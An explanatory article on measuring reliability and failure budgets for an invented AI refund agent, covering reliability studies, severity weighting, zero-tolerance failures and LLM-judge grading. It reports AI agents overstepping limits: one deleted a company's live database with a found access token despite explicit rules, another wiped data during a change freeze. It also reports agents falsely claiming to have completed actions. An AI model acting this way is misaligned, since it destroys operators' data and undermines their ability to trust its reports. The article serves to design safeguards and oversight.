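Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* (September 2026) recommends measuring each important behaviour separately because they fail independently. An agent can base its answers on the right documents and still be slow, or be helpful and occasionally abusive. Grafana, which sells monitoring software, suggests that each behaviour can have its own budget. In the shop's case, the agent would have far exceeded its correctness budget but stayed within the others, so engineers would know what to fix. A single pass or fail for the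 whole task would also catch the wrong decisions, but it would count a late reply and a wrong refund against the same budget.

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) offers a formal way to write such targets down. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics, to cover AI agents. It adds sections on sustainability and on properties of the output, such as conciseness and consistency. It also adds autonomy, which concerns how much an agent has to involve its user. Jouneaux and Cabot include output properties because two correct answers can differ greatly in quality.

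AgentSLA is also a computer language for writing service agreements. Each target compares a named metric with a threshold, and an agreement can join several comparisons with "and". The shop could require 97% correctness and 80% coverage, so a high score on one could not make up for a low score on the other. Two features suit agents particularly well. Each metric has a field for its uncertainty, and a drift metric subtracts the previous period's average from the latest one, which would show whether the agent was getting worse.

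Jouneaux and Cabot's example agreement sets another speed target, an average time to first token of less than one second. Their format can also record a correctness target, but the shop still has to define what counts as a correct refund. They acknowledge that some of their characteristics, such as creativity, have no precise metric yet.

A team can manage only so many budgets, and Google advises choosing no more than five types of indicator for a service. The refund agent could have separate budgets for availability, correctness, coverage and response time, but it doesn't need one for creativity. Some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, are too serious to share a budget with ordinary mistakes.

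### Accuracy and reliability

Even a well-defined success rate leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to see whether reliability had improved along with accuracy. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because they had errors, such as wrong answer keys.

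Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same result, types of action, order of actions and cost | Results still vary between runs, and the order of actions varies more than their type |
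| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models cope well with failures and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score combining both | Confidence matches success better in recent models, but separates right from wrong no better on GAIA |
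| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules and how much harm results | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months and lagged well behind accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still score highly.

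The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers built their score, and they acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable. They also used only one software framework for each benchmark and only 26 airline tasks, which is a small sample. But the study shows that a team can't assume a more accurate model will also be more consistent.

The metric for consistent results is simple enough for the shop to use:

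outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. If the agent approves a valid refund in three out of five attempts, the score is 0.04, and two customers with identical claims could easily receive different answers.

### Fixed and random failures

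Two agents can have the same failure rate and need different repairs. Suppose 4% of the shop's requests involve purchases made with gift cards. Agent A gets all of these wrong and everything else right, while Agent B gets a random 4% of all requests wrong. Each makes about 1,440 mistakes in 30 days.

Repeating each request shows the difference between the two agents. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Averaged over all requests, pass^k stays at 96% for agent A, which fails on the same 4% of requests every time. For agent B, which has a 4% chance of failing on each attempt, it falls to 0.96⁵, or about 82%, over five attempts. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It approaches 100% for agent B as k grows, so it is a poor guide for a shop whose customers usually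 ask once.

The shop could fix agent A by sending gift-card purchases to staff, which would mean 1,440 handovers. That wouldn't work for agent B, but the shop could run agent B twice on each request before paying anyone and pass disagreements to staff. If every decision is yes or no and the errors are independent, the two runs would disagree on about 2,765 requests and agree on a wrong answer in about 58. Running agent A twice would repeat the same mistakes.

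In a newer study, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. They asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some drop is inevitable, because 16 attempts offer more chances to fail than one.

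Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 97.5% on all four attempts, so nearly all of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. On the same measures, GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, fell from 74.8% to 60.9%. The leading models look better in these results than in those of Rabanser and colleagues, whose newest models date from spring 2026, but the tests are very different. Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools, whereas an agent handling a refund makes several decisions in a row and can make a mistake at any of them. They also selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

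Fixed failures may be harder to isolate than the gift-card example suggests. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. An agent might therefore reject a valid claim for a torn jacket on every attempt but approve another that differs only in colour or wording. The shop's engineers need to test similar claims to see how far the mistake extends before the shop sends all torn jackets to staff.

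## Separating failures a budget can hold from failures it cannot

In Google's contacts application, missing profile pictures and leaked private contacts could produce the same number of errors. Only the leak justifies switching the service off, because it could destroy users' basic trust.

If the refund agent showed one customer another customer's address, the invented shop should switch the agent off, even if that means exceeding its availability budget. Requests would fail while the agent was off, and at 50 requests an hour, the shop would use up its monthly budget of 36 failed requests in about 43 minutes. The leak itself would count as one of the 1,080 wrong outcomes allowed by the correctness budget, or less than 0.1% of it.

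A count of failures is a good guide to harm when the failures cost roughly the same. Suppose a typical wrong refund decision costs the shop £20 to put right. Using up the correctness budget of 1,080 failures then costs £21,600, and managers can decide whether changing the agent quickly is worth that much. If one of those failures could cost £500,000, the total depends almost entirely on whether that one happens, and the count no longer helps them decide.

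### Google's budgets of zero

Sloss, who had argued that SREs should give up zero outages as a goal, later limited the argument to certain kinds of failure. Falzone and Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for web services that were largely "stateless". A stateless service keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a failed request leaves no damage behind. Google's products now also face losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulation. Falzone and Sloss describe these as having "error budgets of zero".

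A refund agent isn't stateless either, since it moves money and changes records. If it sends a payment to the wrong person, retrying doesn't bring the money back.

Error budgets and postmortems can't prevent a first disaster, because both only register failures that have already happened. Google therefore adopted STAMP, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. In STAMP, an accident is a loss of control over a whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Engineers try to keep the system out of hazard states, which are conditions that lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad enough. A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks before anything fails, and engineers can still get it out during that time.

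To find hazards, engineers go through the actions that each part of the system can take and ask when each would be unsafe. The method recognises four possibilities, shown here with invented examples from the refund agent:

| How an action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a required action | The agent doesn't alert staff to a stolen customer account |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | The agent pays the wrong customer |
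| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before checking the customer's identity |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps repeating a payment that has already gone through |

The engineers then look for causes. The controller, the part that takes the action, may make a bad decision or receive wrong information. Its instruction may never arrive, or the system receiving it may respond incorrectly.

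Falzone and Sloss illustrate this with an incident at Google in 2021:

1. Google limited the computing resources that some internal services could use. A program called the quota rightsizer lowered the limit for any service that consistently used less than its share.
2. The rightsizer received a wrong figure for how much a critical service was using.
3. It calculated a new limit far below what the service needed. The program was working as designed, but on bad information.
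4. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene.
5. Nobody received notice that a change was waiting.
6. The new limit took effect and caused a significant outage.

Engineers had paid more attention to how the rightsizer calculated limits than to where its figures came from. They made improvements by redesigning other parts of the system and did not give the rightsizer a different error budget. The rightsizer could have met any target for running on time throughout the weeks of danger.

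According to Falzone and Sloss, each analysis takes a few engineer-weeks, and Google has found hundreds of possible accidents this way before they caused an outage. They don't compare losses before and after Google adopted the method, so it is hard to know how many it has prevented. The 2021 incident was also an outage, which an ordinary error budget can count. It is better evidence that serious danger can build up while the usual indicators look healthy.

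The shop can look for such dangers before it has any failures to study. If the agent's login gives access to every customer's record, the shop is in a hazard state from the first day, even if no customer ever sees the wrong address. The analysis is harder for an agent that can run any command, because nobody can list all its possible actions.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account, reported by Information Age, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and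 Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours, which is over three years' worth of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target.

The agent had found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, in a file unrelated to its job. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says PocketOS created the token to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available and this one had the widest access possible, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

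Crane also believed at first that the recent backups were gone and the newest usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that PocketOS had its data back.

Neither side disputes that the token could do far more than its purpose required, or that the deletion took effect immediately. People using Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but programs using its API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for API deletions.

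In a log of completed tasks, this would be one failed coding job. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds, but the hazard began when someone saved the token in that file. PocketOS could have found and replaced the token at any time before the agent found it.

Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. Crane says PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and when asked afterwards, the agent listed the ones it had broken. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from Replit, another coding tool, had wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". A team also freezes changes when it uses up its error budget, but if an agent can still make changes, the freeze depends on the agent obeying it.

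The harm from a deletion depends heavily on whether a copy exists. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a disputed case from October 2026. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted a finished season of a competition show, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor." Whoever deleted it, the backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season from raw footage. PocketOS, by contrast, recovered its data within days because a working copy survived.

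Agents can also cause serious harm without taking the harmful action themselves. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that an agent at Meta gave an engineer faulty guidance. The engineer followed it and, for about two hours, exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who shouldn't have had access. Limiting the agent's permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because the engineer acted with their own permissions.

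These cases show that an agent doing routine work can cause a loss far larger than its usual mistakes, but not how common such losses are, because nobody has published how many tasks these agents complete without incident.

### Weighting failures by severity

The shop could keep a single budget and make serious failures count for more. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI systems. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget per 1,000 requests is 1 point for critical decisions such as credit approval, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments.

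share of budget used = (points ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ points allowed per thousand

The refund agent, as a customer service system with 36,000 requests, would have a budget of 180 points for 30 days. Each leaked address would use 3 points, the same as six trivial failures such as clumsy wording, so the agent could leak 60 addresses without exceeding its budget. The scheme is therefore very lenient about severe failures such as leaks. It is much stricter about ordinary mistakes than the shop's 97% target, because the agent's 1,440 wrong decisions would use 800% of the budget if they were all of medium severity.

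Bajaj's worked example has the same problem, but an arithmetic error hides it. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a total of 5 points. The paper lists this as 50% of the budget and rates the system "warning". The paper's formula actually gives 0.05 points per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget, which counts as "healthy". The system would need 34 critical failures in the month to exceed its budget.

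Raising the weights doesn't help much. If a leak counted for 180 points, one leak would use up the refund agent's whole budget and a second would trigger nothing further. The leak would also drop out of the calculation after 30 days. A weight that large amounts to a rule that every leak requires a response, and writing that rule directly is simpler.

Weighting works better for losses that can be added together. The shop could measure overpayments in pounds, so an £80 refund on an £8 purchase would count as £72. If the payment system refused any refund above £200, no single overpayment could use more than 1% of a £21,600 budget. The limit matters more than the weights because it keeps every overpayment small enough to budget for.

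Rabanser and colleagues also use severity weights, but only within a separate safety score:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes the two agents. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and treat safety as a hard constraint, so better results elsewhere can't offset any worsening. In their tests, the newest models rarely committed severe violations, but the researchers think even occasional ones, such as exposing personal data, may be a reason not to deploy an agent where the stakes are high.

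### A disaster once in 100,000 tasks

Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster on each task. It avoids disaster 99.999% of the time, which sounds excellent. The chance of at least one disaster in n tasks is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Period | Tasks | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,200 | about 1% |
| 30 days | 36,000 | about 30% |
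| One year | 438,000 | about 99% |

The agent would still get through 90 days without a disaster about a third of the time. A manager who saw only those three months might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent was safe. To bring the yearly chance of a disaster down to 1%, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 44 million tasks. The shop would need a century to handle that many, so it couldn't confirm the rate by watching the agent work.

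This calculation assumes that every task carries the same independent risk. Disasters may instead cluster, for example after a release that gives the agent access to the wrong records. More months would then pass without a disaster, but the months with disasters would have more of them.

Growth makes the problem worse. If the shop had ten times as many requests, a 97% target would allow ten times as many wrong decisions, which is reasonable because the shop would also have more income and more staff to correct them. But the chance of a disaster within 30 days would rise from 30% to 97%, and a larger shop may not be able to survive more disasters.

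### Attackers can try again

The 1 in 100,000 figure also holds only if nobody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a false claim has a 1% chance of fooling the refund agent. A customer who makes 100 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Even for the same agent, the number of successful attacks depends on how many people attack it, how often each one tries and what they learn from earlier attempts. A failure rate measured on honest customers is little help in estimating any of this. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their tests, so an agent that coped well with their broken tools and reworded instructions might still be easy to trick.

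Fixed failures are especially useful to attackers. An agent that wrongly approves every gift-card claim worded in a particular way may make very few mistakes while nobody knows the wording. Once someone posts it online, the agent will fail as often as people use it. If 100 people each made five claims with that wording, their 500 refunds would use 46% of the shop's correctness budget.

The shop can make repeated attempts harder by limiting each account to, say, three claims a month. An attacker with one account would then have about a 3% chance of success. With 50 accounts, the attacker gets 150 attempts and a 78% chance, so the limit only works if opening new accounts is also difficult.

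Some fraud can still fit within a budget. The shop may prefer losing a few small refunds to questioning every honest customer. But if it investigates only after the monthly total reaches a threshold, attackers can keep taking money as long as they stay below it. Staff should investigate a repeated pattern however much of the budget remains.

### Pass-or-fail limits

Banks face the same problem with agents that can move money. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent a bank uses. It would state where and how independently the agent works, which actions it may take and what controls apply to it. Hsu formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks.

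Each document would include "floors", which are conditions an agent must meet however well it performs on average. In one example, a coding agent fails if it attempts a catastrophic action during the test. In another, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime must not invent any facts in its written account of a case. That agent would fail for one invented fact in 1,000 otherwise perfect accounts.

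Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, graded by how hard they are to undo and how much they can lead to. Five of them apply readily to the refund agent:

| Action class | Hsu and colleagues' rating | Refund agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Not rated | Looking up an order |
| Drafting for a person | Fully reversible | Preparing a note for staff |
| Communicating outside the company | Hard to reverse | Telling a customer the decision |
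| Moving funds | Irreversible | Paying a refund |
| Changing access or infrastructure | Irreversible and adds to other risks | Raising its own refund limit |

Irreversible actions aren't always severe. The shop may never recover an £8 refund it paid by mistake, but it can easily bear the loss. The classification doesn't rate reading because it leaves out data leaks caused by security weaknesses, yet the shop's worst failure might begin with the agent reading the wrong customer's record. Hsu and colleagues deal with this partly by recording the sensitivity of an agent's data separately.

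The floor for the coding agent covers attempted actions as well as completed ones, and the shop's could too. Suppose a control blocks 25 attempts by the refund agent to open another customer's order. No customer has been harmed, but the shop now knows that only the control is preventing a leak. Since each blocked attempt is harmless, the shop can count them like ordinary failures and investigate a rise before anything gets through.

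Passing a floor doesn't prove that a disaster is unlikely. An agent that causes one disaster per 100,000 tasks would pass a test of 1,000 typical tasks about 99% of the time. Tests designed to provoke the failure are more likely to find it, and Hsu and colleagues recommend including hostile instructions and attempts to make the agent break its limits. Their paper is a draft for comment, and they have not yet tried the method on agents in use at banks.

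### What a budget of zero requires

One objection to a target of zero failures is that nobody can achieve it. Google's engineers reject 100% reliability as a target for almost every service, and an agent that can read addresses always has some chance of revealing one. Even aviation accepts a rate above zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

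A budget of zero is better understood as a rule than as a prediction, so the objection doesn't hold. The rule is that engineers must work to prevent the first case, and that a single case triggers a response however well the agent is doing otherwise. A very low target like aviation's can help them decide how much protection to build, but it doesn't make a leaked address acceptable, even if a shop has gone nine years without one.

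Falzone and Sloss sometimes write as if zero were achievable, as when they call for "absolute prevention". Elsewhere they describe the aim as managing known and potential hazards rather than proving that no problems exist. The shop can do that by limiting what the agent is able to do:

- The agent's login opens only the orders of the customer it is talking to.
- The payment system refuses any refund above £200 and stops all refunds once they reach £3,000 in an hour.
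- Payments wait 24 hours before they leave, so staff can cancel them.
- The agent can't delete order records, and the shop keeps copies where the agent's login doesn't work.

None of these measures depends on the agent following an instruction, but they do inconvenience customers. If refunds average £30, a busy hour with 120 requests could bring £3,600 of legitimate claims, and some customers would have to wait. Delayed payments will also annoy customers who are owed money.

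Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and keeping the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. A delay isn't enough on its own. In Google's quota incident, a delay of several weeks didn't help because nobody knew about the change. The shop therefore needs to alert someone when an unusual payment is waiting.

Some risk will remain, and managers should decide before launch whether they can accept it. If they can't, the agent shouldn't have the access that creates the risk. For example, an agent could judge most refund requests without seeing a customer's address. Managers still weigh risk against usefulness when they choose what the agent may do, but they don't revisit that decision just because the agent had few failures in a month.

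The shop also has to keep the list of zero-budget failures short. If it included every wrong refund decision, 1,440 mistakes in 30 days would mean an emergency every half hour, and staff would soon stop treating them as emergencies. A workable division might look like this:

| Failure | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Server error | Availability budget |
| Late reply | Response time budget |
| Wrong refund decision within the £200 limit | Correctness budget |
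| The same trick used by several customers | Investigation, whatever remains of the budget |
| A customer's address shown to someone else | Budget of zero |
| Refund above the £200 limit | Budget of zero, because the control has failed |
| Order records deleted with no working copy | Budget of zero |

An incident can belong in the zero category even when the immediate loss is small. If the refund limit is £200, a £210 refund costs only £10 more than the limit allows, but it means the payment system has stopped enforcing that limit, and the next refund could be £20,000.

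Better design can also move a failure out of the zero category. Once staff have practised restoring the order records and know that it takes 20 minutes, a deletion causes only a short outage. At 50 requests an hour, about 17 requests would fail, which fits within the availability budget. The shop should still find out why the agent was able to delete the records.

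## Measuring failures that raise no error

The invented shop allows its refund agent 1,080 wrong outcomes in 30 days, but neither the server nor the payment system marks an outcome as wrong. The shop has five other possible sources of grades, which differ in accuracy, cost and delay.

### Five sources of grades

| Source | Accuracy | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | High for facts in the records, none for matters of judgement | Engineering for each rule, then almost nothing | Seconds |
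| Complaints and reversals | Often right about individual cases, but most mistakes never appear | Almost nothing | Days to weeks |
| Judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) | Varies widely | A few thousand tokens or more per task | Seconds to minutes |
| Human audit | Best for matters of judgement, though reviewers disagree | Minutes of staff time per task | Days |
| Test tasks with known answers | High, but only for the test tasks | Writing and updating the tasks | Minutes |

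A program can check the final state after all 36,000 tasks and catch an agent that falsely claims to have paid a refund. Such claims are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs by eight model families on a successor to the customer service test τ-bench and found that in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't.

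State checks can also be wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that automatic checks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Usually the check had rejected an acceptable result; otherwise the task was impossible. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs where the check read specific fields in business records, as the shop's checks would, but 24 is a small sample. Because they reviewed only failures, their figures don't measure how often checks pass bad work.

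Complaints come late and from a biased selection of customers. Suppose 900 of the agent's 1,440 mistakes leave a customer short and a third of those customers complain. The shop would count 300 failures, or 0.8%, and believe it was well within its 3% budget. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents involving AI systems as silent, meaning they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. That set can't include incidents nobody noticed.

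Judges can grade every task quickly, but their quality varies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by phone-operating agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the human annotators agreed with one another 88.4% of the time. With one model, the simplest method used about 3,500 tokens per run, while a more elaborate one used 21,900 but did no better. Accuracy alone is a poor measure for the shop. About half of the phone runs were failures, but the refund agent fails on only 4% of its tasks, so a judge that passed everything would be 96% accurate.

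The information given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that handles refunds, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs containing one deliberate fault each. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. It also flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, such as paying without checking eligibility. It flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

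When the same model read every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of this kind and none of the correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. Each fault was a single departure from a fixed procedure, which is probably easier to spot than a real failure. Advani tested five judges on real failures, and none was good at telling a false claim of success from a true one. Given one of each, the best judge would rate the false claim as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges, which were models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do better, but the shop can't assume so without testing its own judge.

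The judge's verdict must also be included in the failure count. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore in *Catching One in Five*. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 generated test conversations, and the agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. None of these notes affected the gate, because its developers had set it to check only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

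Human audit is the best way to settle questions such as whether a jacket's lining was torn on arrival, but it is slow and reviewers miss things. At five minutes each, 400 tasks take about 33 hours. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of the eight conversations where the reviewers disagreed, one had missed a real defect. The shop should have two people review at least some tasks and settle their disagreements before counting.

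### What a judge's mistakes do to the budget

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good tasks that it passes. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It then misses 20% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the good tasks.

| | Flawless agent | Agent exactly on target | Agent with 4% failures |
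|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 0 | 1,080 | 1,440 |
| Real failures flagged | 0 | 864 | 1,152 |
| Good tasks flagged | 1,080 | 1,048 | 1,037 |
| Total flagged | 1,080 | 1,912 | 2,189 |
| Reported failure rate | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

If a judge wrongly flags 3% of good tasks, a flawless agent appears to use up its whole error budget. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% appears to fail 6.1% of the time, and almost half of the flagged tasks are fine. False flags add this much because the agent completes 24 good tasks for every failure. If the judge caught every failure but still flagged 3% of good tasks, the reported rate would rise to 6.9%, even further from the true rate.

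Judges can also err in the other direction. With these two rates, the mistakes cancel out when the true failure rate is about 13%. Above that, the judge reports too few failures.

Grafana Labs recommends calculating a pass rate from a judge's verdicts and comparing it with the target. Only a perfect agent would reach a 97% pass rate with the shop's judge.

The shop's judge is invented but realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Some judges do much worse, such as the language models that graded web agents in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. If the shop's judge recognised good refund decisions at those lower rates, it would wrongly flag at least 12,000 of them a month.

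### Correcting the judged rate

If the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards to the true failure rate. Flagged tasks are either real failures that the judge caught or good tasks that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

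The flagged rate is the share of all tasks that the judge marks as failures. For the agent that appears to fail 6.08% of the time, the calculation is:

(0.0608 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308 ÷ 0.77 = 0.04

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates, as above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles. It also provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge.

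The shop has to estimate the judge's error rates from tasks that people have also graded, and uncertainty in those estimates matters a great deal when failures are rare. If the true specificity were 96%, the same flagged rate would mean that 2.7% of tasks failed and the agent met its target. At 98%, it would mean that 5.2% failed. GPT-5.4's specificity of 96.8% came from 94 pairs, of which it got three wrong. A sample that small is compatible with a false-flag rate from about 1% to 9%, which is too wide a range for a 3% budget.

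The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad tasks at the same rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it alongside any corrected figure, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes 1.3 points in the result with the shop's index of 0.77, and would become 10 points with an index of 0.1.

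A judge's index can depend on which model it is grading. In Fiedler's experiment, one judge had an index of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the more accurate one look worse.

The same problem can arise when a team updates its agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version left an average error of 19.5 percentage points, while comparing the two versions' uncorrected scores gave an average error of 3.8 points. For a typical agent, the three judges accepted 40% to 66% of the faulty code changes, and they accepted more of them from more capable agents. Refund decisions may be easier to judge than code, but the shop should still measure its judge's error rates again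 after a major update.

The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. With the shop's two rates, for example, it would give a failure rate of −3.9%. Similarly, the gate on Zhang and colleagues' coffee agent had flagged no failures, so only human review could show that there were any.

A shop that mainly wants to know whether its agent has missed the target could test the flagged rate against a cutoff. The judge would flag 5.3% of tasks from an agent exactly on target, so the cutoff should be near 5.3% rather than at 3%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to adjust such a cutoff for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

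Since the correction requires human grades anyway, the shop could count the failures among the tasks that people graded, which would be more accurate in this case. Under the formula that Lee and colleagues use, grading 400 random tasks to measure the judge would give a corrected failure rate accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Counting failures in the same 400 tasks would be accurate to within about 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots' answers, where none of their seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve on them.

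### How many tasks to audit

Suppose staff audit 400 randomly chosen tasks and find 12 failures, a rate of exactly 3%. Another 400 tasks would probably contain a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 12 failures in 400 tasks, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 620 to 1,860 wrong outcomes in 30 days. Staff therefore can't tell from this audit whether the agent met its 97% target.

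| Tasks audited | Failures found | 95% interval | Staff time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 8 hours |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 33 hours |
| 1,500 | 45 | 2.2% to 4.0% | 125 hours |
| 6,000 | 180 | 2.6% to 3.5% | 500 hours |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many audits. When an agent is very close to its target, the extra audits may never be worth the effort, and the shop may have to accept that it can't tell a 2.9% failure rate from a 3.1% one. Large problems are much easier to confirm. If staff found 40 failures in 400 tasks, the interval would be about 7% to 13%, and the agent would clearly have missed its target.

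The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of tasks audited and hardly at all on their share of the total. A shop with ten times as many requests could also audit 400 tasks and estimate its failure rate just as precisely.

The judge can make an audit more efficient by helping staff choose which tasks to review. If they audit 100 of the tasks that the judge flagged and 300 of those it passed, they might find the following:

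| Judge's verdict | All tasks | Tasks audited | Failures found | Estimated failures in all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,189 | 100 | 53 | 1,160 |
| Passed | 33,811 | 300 | 3 | 338 |
| Total | 36,000 | 400 | 56 | 1,498 (4.2%) |

This estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a simple random sample of 400. The shop has to scale up each group separately, because 56 failures out of 400 would otherwise look like a failure rate of 14%. It also can't skip the tasks the judge passed, since that would leave out more than 300 failures. Staff should review the two groups mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so they aren't influenced by them.

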